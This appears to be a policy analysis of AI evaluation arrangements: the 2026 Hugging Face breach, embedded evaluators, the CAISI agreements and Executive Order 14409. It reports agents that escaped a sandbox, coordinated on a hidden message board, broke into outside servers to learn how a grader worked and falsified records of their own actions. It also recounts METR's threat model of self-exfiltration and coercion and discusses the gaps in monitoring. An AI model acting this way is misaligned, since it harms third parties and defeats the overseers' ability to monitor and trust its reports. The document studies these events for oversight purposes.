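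Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into it during ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which a model must exploit a software flaw to recover a hidden string. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks may have no solution. The company had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no intended route to the open internet.

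Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They learned to leave each other messages on a software service inside OpenAI, and then to reach the internet through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

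The agents could already work out the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the grader to check how they had reached those answers, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in couldn't have raised their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, over three days the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected login credentials, and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this the next day.

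OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, one team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. The responders took the service offline, repaired it, and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. The agents built a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

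OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. After the incident, it locked away the prototype and paused some training. It also began requiring monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in an evaluation.

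Anthropic also disclosed breaches. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company said on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic's test setup was partly at fault, as the test setup was in UK AISI's own July incidents, and examining only the finished models would not have revealed this.

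### Which models the institutes had seen

UK AISI had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI (2026) cited that evaluation in its first account of the breach. OpenAI had also gone through a US government access process before Sol's wider release, though it did not name CAISI when describing that process.

There is no public sign that either institute had access to the prototype. OpenAI wrote that only a small number of its own staff used it, for internal research, and mentioned no government testing.

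Tests of Sol before its release gave a partial warning. OpenAI reported in the system card for the GPT-5.6 models that Sol could find vulnerabilities but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself, and that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks. In July, Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. A model that can't complete an attack alone may still carry out part of one when it shares a message board with agents running a more persistent model, and testing a single model would not reveal this.

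The agreements do not clearly cover training or internal use. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the 2024 American memoranda as concerning models intended for public release. The British pledge also concerns such models, so a prototype that a company never plans to release falls outside both. A company could still offer one to the institutes, but the announced terms contain no such request.

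### The argument about internal deployment

METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, eighteen months before the breach. It argued against relying on release tests because agents working inside a company could sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. Some of this could happen during training, so testing before public release would come too late to prevent it. METR also pointed out that governments require strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens or build nuclear technology long before anyone uses the results. It added that companies that develop models in secret expose the public to a risk that people don't know about and haven't accepted.

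The Hugging Face breach supports the main part of this argument, since a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use harmed outsiders. It is weaker evidence for the more alarming possibilities, because the agents were trying to pass a test and some refused to join in when they found the message board. But agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Monitoring that relies on those records could miss something worse.

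A second case came from ordinary internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and given to a limited group of staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built better evaluations. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for a long time on real tasks, and an institute with a few weeks before a launch has little chance to see them.

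The usual reply is that most misuse requires release. A novice who wants help with a pathogen can't get it from a model that stays on a company's computers, unless someone steals the model or an employee abuses it. Release also expands access from a few thousand staff at most to millions of strangers, so a test just before release can still come in time for the largest group of people who might cause harm. For example, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, which is useful to know before the public has access.

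The reply holds for misuse, but it doesn't address METR's point about what models do on their own. Models may be more dangerous inside a company than in public, because staff often run them without the protections that customers get. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. An institute that tests only the customer product may therefore be testing a safer version than the one staff use.

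How much this matters depends on what share of the risk arises before release, which nobody has measured. Suppose a developer's models carry 100 units of expected harm, of which 70 require a release and 30 arise earlier. If a release test leads to a fix that removes 10% of the harm that requires a release, the fix prevents 7 units. If q, the chance that the developer would have made the fix anyway, is 60%, the agreement gets credit for 2.8 of those units. Applying the 10% to all 100 units would raise that credit to 4. The share that arises before release is probably growing, because developers now run large numbers of capable agents in their own research, often able to use other software.

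### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had begun to address this gap before July. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' full written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a release was due.

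The breach led OpenAI to invite Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days on its premises and read records that the company supplied. There were so many records that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their remit mostly excluded OpenAI's planned remedies and the question of why training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent investigations that would cover both, and expects that a full one could take weeks or months.

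In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. These are embedded evaluators, assessors with continuing access beyond a single test before release. Anthropic announced its terms in October and OpenAI in November:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
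|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff get laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Limited access for a narrow review |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff, for four months |
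| METR, at OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and whether its monitoring can recognise such behaviour | "Agreed access", with the scope of the monitoring assessment still under discussion in November |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and, in 2027, how it uses them in release decisions | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
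| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further |

METR has the strongest terms of Anthropic's outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is building three tiers of access with different rights. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish, while evaluators in the middle tier can publish without it.

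OpenAI kept more control. It can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though not simply because the information is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA* (2026). Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI may limit the supporting evidence. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

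Altman had pledged the employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI's terms fall short of that access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI called this a first phase, so the access may widen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also tied the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

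### Embedded evaluators and government testers compared

Embedded evaluators can see things that no release test would show them, such as how a company monitors its own agents. UK AISI and CAISI had detailed access in 2025, but they were examining protections for a product. METR and Redwood studied OpenAI's internal monitoring in an embedded pilot that began on 21 July and found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

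Before Sol's release, METR received a version of the model without safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) still cautioned that testers can't settle some risks before deployment without deep access inside the company.

Classified knowledge still gives government testers one clear advantage. The reported terms for embedded evaluators don't include anything like CAISI's classified testing. SecureBio can judge whether a model gives good general advice in biology, but it presumably can't check an answer against secret information about a particular weapon. METR's six staff at Anthropic can't either, however many internal documents they read.

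Neither kind of tester is fully independent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their embedded evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual team members. METR took no payment for its work on the breach, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. Wijk and colleagues also admitted that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Irving had described much the same pressure at UK AISI.

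There is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and be invited back. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any outside evaluator.

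A developer can probably end either arrangement, because both are voluntary. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but a bank can't remove its inspectors. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI ends after four months anyway. Government testers face a risk that METR doesn't, because a minister or president can cut their budget or change their priorities.

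For flaws in safeguards, embedded evaluators raise q for government testing. If METR already has a risk assessor's access inside Anthropic, someone else is more likely to find and fix a weakness that UK AISI would have caught. In the example above, raising q from 60% to 75% cuts the credit for the government test from 2.8 units to 1.75. The change applies only from the date the evaluators start work, so it does not affect the estimates for the 2025 fixes.

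Government testing currently gets almost no credit for reducing risks that arise before release, because the institutes don't see the models involved, not because q is high. An embedded evaluator can help address the other 30 units of risk. If its findings led to changes that removed 20% of those units, and there was an even chance that the company would have made the changes anyway, the evaluator would get credit for 3 units.

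An even chance seems reasonable even for companies with large safety teams, because people at OpenAI noticed the warning signs in May, June and July without stopping the evaluations for good. An outsider who saw the same signs might have pressed harder, or might have accepted the same reassurances. OpenAI has since introduced rules on who must respond to an alert and how quickly, which should raise q for similar incidents.

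A government institute's q should stay lowest in classified weapons testing, where embedded evaluators can't take its place.

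## The 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the executive order that followed

Microsoft signed testing agreements in Britain and the United States on 5 May 2026, citing the governments' specialised knowledge. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that tests for national-security risks depend on expertise "uniquely held" by institutions such as CAISI and UK AISI.

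CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI on the same day. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 set a precedent only if they made these later ones more likely.

### What the companies signed

The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do joint research with the developers. The 2024 memoranda had the same outline, but the emphasis in NIST's announcements changed from "AI Safety Research" in 2024 to "National Security Testing" in 2026. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified settings, and developers often supply models with reduced safeguards. Testers from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. NIST also expects the agreements to inform officials about international competition in AI, which has little to do with whether a particular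 model is safe.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson called the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships "ongoing" under the renegotiated memoranda. The announcement doesn't describe the new wording, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires more or less of the two companies. CAISI's total of more than 40 completed evaluations includes assessments made after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests is probably smaller.

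Google DeepMind had signed a research memorandum with UK AISI five months earlier, on 11 December 2025, covering "foundational security and safety research" (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). The company signed a wider memorandum with the British government, which also gives British scientists priority access to Google's AI tools for science (UK government, 2025, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*). That memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and includes no financial commitments (UK government, 2025).

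Microsoft's British agreement covers research on testing for high-risk capabilities, on safeguards against them, and on how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft took two and a half years to reach this specific agreement after joining the 2023 pledge to give the British institute early access.

Neither institute has announced a testing agreement with Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, and UK AISI hasn't announced one with xAI. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reported that every major American developer of the most advanced models now takes part, which is true only if Meta is not counted among them. Meta and Nvidia did sign the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

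Meta's absence matters because its models are capable enough to cause the same kind of trouble. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. The security firm Irregular had misconfigured the test, which gave the model unintended internet access.

The institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. But such tests happen after release, when the developer can no longer recall the model.

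### Why three more companies signed

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI could have encouraged, in two ways, other companies to sign. Once those two had accepted government testing, a rival that refused would look careless to customers and officials. Testing their unreleased models also gave CAISI's staff practice, which made the centre a more useful partner for the next company. NIST said the new agreements "build on" the earlier partnerships, which fits either explanation.

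However, Tom's Hardware noted that the May agreements came one day after reports that the White House was considering a much stronger measure, mandatory review of models before release. It identified the catalyst as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. A company that expects a mandatory rule has a reason to sign a voluntary agreement, because officials may then decide that they don't need the rule.

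The press reports can't have caused the signatures, because one day is too short to negotiate three agreements and renegotiate two more. But the companies may have learned of the plans from officials weeks earlier, and the four weeks since the Mythos announcement could have been enough to finish talks already under way.

The government also had its own plans before Mythos. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026), the agreements fulfilled the administration's July 2025 pledge to work with technology companies on vetting models for national-security risks. Officials would therefore probably have approached the largest developers even if Anthropic and OpenAI had never signed. Google and Microsoft had accepted the idea of early government access in 2023, nine months before the first American memoranda.

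A little over 20 months passed between the first American signatures and the next ones, which is slow if companies were copying their rivals. The delay may have come from the government's side, since the administration changed in January 2025 and the centre received a new name and priorities that June. Several kinds of evidence would help tell the explanations apart:

| Evidence | Expected if companies followed the first signers | Expected if Mythos and a possible mandatory rule drove them | What is public |
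|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | New agreements reuse the 2024 wording | New wording centres on cyber and national security | Same outline, new emphasis, and CAISI rewrote the older agreements too |
| Company statements | References to rivals or industry practice | References to new dangers or expected rules | Microsoft cites government expertise and the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks |
| Start of talks | Late 2024 or 2025 | After 7 April 2026 | Not disclosed |
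| Timing of signatures | Spread over months | Close together | CAISI announced all three on one day |
| Agreements abroad | Similar agreements wherever rivals have signed | Mainly in the United States | Google DeepMind signed in Britain in December 2025, Microsoft in May 2026 |

Knowing when the talks began would settle the most. If Google had approached CAISI in the autumn of 2024, Mythos could not explain why Google wanted an agreement. The other evidence is weaker. Microsoft didn't mention Anthropic or OpenAI, but companies rarely admit to following a competitor. CAISI may also have finished the three agreements at different times and announced them together for publicity.

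Google signed its British memorandum four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, which suggests that the model doesn't explain all the agreements. But Google had been working with UK AISI for years, so it didn't need an American example to sign it either.

On this evidence, the government's own plans and the alarm over Mythos probably did more to bring about the 2026 agreements than the 2024 agreements did. As a rough judgement, the 2024 agreements raised the chance of a later agreement by 5 percentage points each for Google and Microsoft, and by 10 points for xAI. The figure for xAI is higher because the company was not part of the 2023 pledge and had more reason to worry about being the only one of the five without an agreement.

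The xAI agreement may also prevent more harm than the others. TIME reported in August 2025 that the company had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released the month before, so outside testers may have more to find. If, using invented values, an agreement with Google or Microsoft prevents 4 units of harm and one with xAI prevents 8, the precedent effect is 0.2 units each for Google and Microsoft and 0.8 for xAI, or 1.2 in total. The new signers and CAISI share credit for that total with Anthropic and OpenAI.

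### Gemini 2.5 Pro as a test of the norm

Signed agreements are one sign of a precedent, and another is whether a company gives early access when it is in a hurry to launch. Google faced that choice in March 2025, seven months after the first American agreements, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company said the model beat its rivals on industry tests by "meaningful margins".

Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, including Gemini Ultra before its launch. When journalists asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson's statement didn't answer, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google confirmed only months later that it had given UK AISI the model, and that it had done so after the release. TIME's account gives this order of events:

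| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report |
| By 3 April | Google has offered the model to all its free users; its head of product for Gemini calls the release "experimental" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions outside testers without naming them |
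| 29 August | UK lawmakers publish a letter of complaint |

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group organised and about 60 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies signed, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. The lawmakers objected that Google had released the model without a safety report, that the later model card gave no real detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether UK AISI had tested the model. They also rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it.

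The letter asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timetable for safety reports on future models, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, along with the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) said that Google's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" as part of the development process, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This is consistent with UK AISI's late access only if that process continues after hundreds of millions of people can use the model. A reader could easily have taken the statement to mean that UK AISI had tested the model before its release.

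Google probably didn't breach the Seoul commitments by giving UK AISI late access, because they call for safety tests before deployment but for outside evaluators only "as appropriate". Google's silence is harder to defend, because the company had promised to disclose how, "if at all", governments were involved in testing. The late access also conflicts with the Bletchley pledge, though not clearly with the looser wording of June 2023.

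The harm from this lapse was probably small, since Google's own tests found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, but not dangerous ones. The lapse matters more as evidence about the norm, because a company that had promised early access, and had given it before, could skip it with no penalty beyond bad publicity. The letter warned that other companies would take safety commitments less seriously if Google treated them as optional. That effect would make Δp negative in the formula.

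Google signed its British memorandum less than four months after the letter and the American agreement five months after that. The public criticism may have helped, but British ministers also wanted a wider partnership with the company. The American agreement appears to narrow the gap that Google used in 2025, because CAISI's announcement describes evaluating models "before they are publicly available", which is closer to the lawmakers' definition of deployment than to Google's.

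### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the new agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had nearly signed an earlier version in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the event after inviting AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

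The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop classified benchmarks for measuring a model's cyber ability. They consult other officials, including the director of NIST.
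2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

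The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so officials may see it more than 30 days before its public release, although the order sets no minimum.

Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test questions, and for attackers to learn which abilities worry the government. But developers can't predict from the order alone whether their models will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible.

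The definition's threshold also measures only cyber ability, so a model that gave excellent help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's agreements are the only announced American arrangement for testing such a model before release.

### The framework of August 2026

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, so observers had expected to read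 it.

Officials went through the framework the next day at the White House with companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, so the process reached beyond the five companies with CAISI agreements. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that the companies had agreed to the proposed arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The companies may have agreed at the meeting without signing anything.

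Nolan's sources described parts of the framework. It covers closed models that are among the most capable available and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Developers should submit models as close to launch as possible, not early versions. Officials from several agencies would review them in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used each model.

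Testing a nearly finished model shows officials what customers will get, but it leaves little time for large changes, and the government would not see an early prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach. One reported rule might reduce the risks inside companies by limiting employees' access to the model during the review. That would protect against internal misuse for at most a month, and the developer may already have used the model internally for much longer.

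The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. This makes some sense for Chinese developers, who are unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA. But Haigh, of Britain's NCSC, expects attackers to have open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027, so the framework would leave out models that anyone could use for an attack. Some American companies that publish their weights also fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them.

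The process is also less voluntary in practice than on paper. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic on stronger security before making them available. In July the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. A developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic would have good reason to cooperate.

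This lowers the credit a company gets for volunteering. If officials could have obtained the same access by threatening export controls, q is higher for any fix that follows from the test. But nobody knows how often the government would use that power, and a company that cooperates early may give testers more time and information than one acting under threat.

Critics objected from both sides. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Vivek Chilukuri, quoted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), argued that the approach could work for a time but that relying on companies' goodwill for national security "seems untenable". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the process would have gaps if developers declined to take part,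 the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

### One agency setting the standard and judging against it

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy, made a more specific criticism on 9 October. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, argues that the order gives the NSA director authority both to set the standard for a covered frontier model and to decide whether a given model meets it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake in either step.

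The order spreads authority a little more widely than this suggests. The Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmarks, and the NSA director must consult several officials. But all of them belong to the government, and the director makes the final decision. If the benchmarks missed an important kind of attack, an agency that had helped design them might not notice the gap when judging a model.

If the NSA wrongly decides that a model is covered, the developer loses at most a month, and only if it chooses to take part. Wrongly deciding that a dangerous model isn't covered is more serious, because the developer can then release it without this review and may cite the decision as reassurance. Independent checks are therefore most useful for models that fall just below the threshold.

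Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the department.

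This would make the process independent of developers but less so of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the assessors. The assessors could still catch technical errors, but they would be less likely to challenge a decision made for political reasons, such as favouring one company over another.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order has none. Early access has commercial as well as security value. A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can find and fix weaknesses in its own software before criminals have the same model, while a rival without access has to wait.

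### An extension of the agreements or a different programme

Executive Order 14409 doesn't cancel CAISI's agreements, and both arrangements offer the government early access to unreleased models. They differ in most other respects:

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and CISA, which consult NIST |
| Risks tested | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
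| Models | Chosen under unpublished terms | Closed models above a classified threshold, according to press reports |
| Access | Before and after release, with no announced length | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Use of the results | Improvements to the product and knowledge for government | Early access for defenders of critical infrastructure |

The last difference matters most in judging how far each counts as risk reduction. A CAISI test lowers risk mainly when the developer changes its model. The order can lower risk even if the model stays the same, because the partners use the model to repair their own systems before its wider release.

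Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model brings 100 units of expected harm from cyberattacks in its first year, and that the trusted partners would suffer 30 of them. If a month of early access lets the partners prevent a tenth of those 30 units, the benefit is 3 units. Developers might well have given early access without the order, since Anthropic had already done so for selected companies through Project Glasswing two months earlier. If the chance of that is 50%, the order's expected contribution is 1.5 units, and much of the credit for those belongs to the organisations that do the repairs.

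The order also shortens the precedent effect of the first signatures. If half of the earlier estimate of 1.2 units comes from cyber testing, and the August framework would have brought Google, Microsoft and xAI into that testing anyway, the first signatures brought it forward by only three months. That is a quarter of the year, so the cyber half falls from 0.6 to 0.15 units. The order doesn't cover biological and chemical testing, so that half stays at 0.6 units and the total falls to 0.75.

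The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. The renegotiated CAISI agreements had moved in the same direction a month earlier, with classified testing and national-security aims. The order, however, gives the leading role to agencies other than CAISI.

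The Tech Policy Press opinion article *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argued that the president should have built on CAISI's existing agreements and tests to create a robust public standard for evaluating AI systems, and that his order instead strengthened the intelligence agencies and a few powerful companies. A public standard would let outsiders check the government's decisions, but the most sensitive cyber tests would probably stay secret under any arrangement, as UK AISI's most sensitive biology results already do.

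The order may replace much of CAISI's cyber testing of the largest closed models, since a developer has little reason to go through two similar reviews in the weeks before a launch. CAISI's staff could also carry out some of the NSA's tests, in which case the change would mostly be in who directs the work.

The order could crowd out CAISI's biological and chemical testing. Developers have a limited number of staff who can prepare special versions of a model and support outside testers. If the NSA gets the model first and takes up most of those people's time, CAISI may receive it too late to test whether it helps people make biological or chemical weapons, the area where q for government testing is lowest.

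## The US testing centre under two administrations

Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute ten weeks before the presidential election of November 2024. That summer, the Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which had led to the institute's creation. Anyone assessing the value of the agreements had to guess whether the institute would still exist a year later.

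Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. But the Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST and could keep it running without the order, and the institute's testing memoranda with developers didn't depend on the order either. The best evidence that the testing survived the change of government is that staff at the institute, by then renamed CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

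### Lutnick's new mission

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the institute's renaming in June 2025 in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He didn't name a standard that had limited anyone, and the old institute could hardly have limited companies with voluntary guidelines and agreements. His complaint makes more sense as criticism of Biden's AI policy in general than of the testing.

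The mission Lutnick announced was narrower than the old one. In 2024 the institute and the two companies had agreed to work on safety risks without listing them. The new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a tester can show today, such as a model that writes working attack code, over dangers that may appear only in later models. He also included "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of foreign adversaries, so the list doesn't cover an American model that deceives its own developer.

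In practice the staff could go beyond this list, since "such as" introduces only examples. NIST's page for the centre features staff research on models that cheat in tests of AI agents. In autumn 2026 the centre also published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The centre's written mission hardly changed when it got its third name, apart from "SI" replacing "AI". In 2026 the centre lost two directors and control of its own publications, but its official purpose did not change, so the mission statement is a poor guide to what happened that year.

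### Two directors and a flat budget

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026 and lost the post four days later. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that the White House demanded his resignation after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article from June, reports that some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Neither account attributes his removal to his competence.

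His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his main job. In November the centre still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press.

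The technical team fared better than its leaders. The centre has had departures, but in July Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still its head of AI safety. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the staff were widely regarded as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. But other agencies and the companies deal with the director, so a centre with a temporary one can still run good tests but has nobody senior enough to insist that officials read the results.

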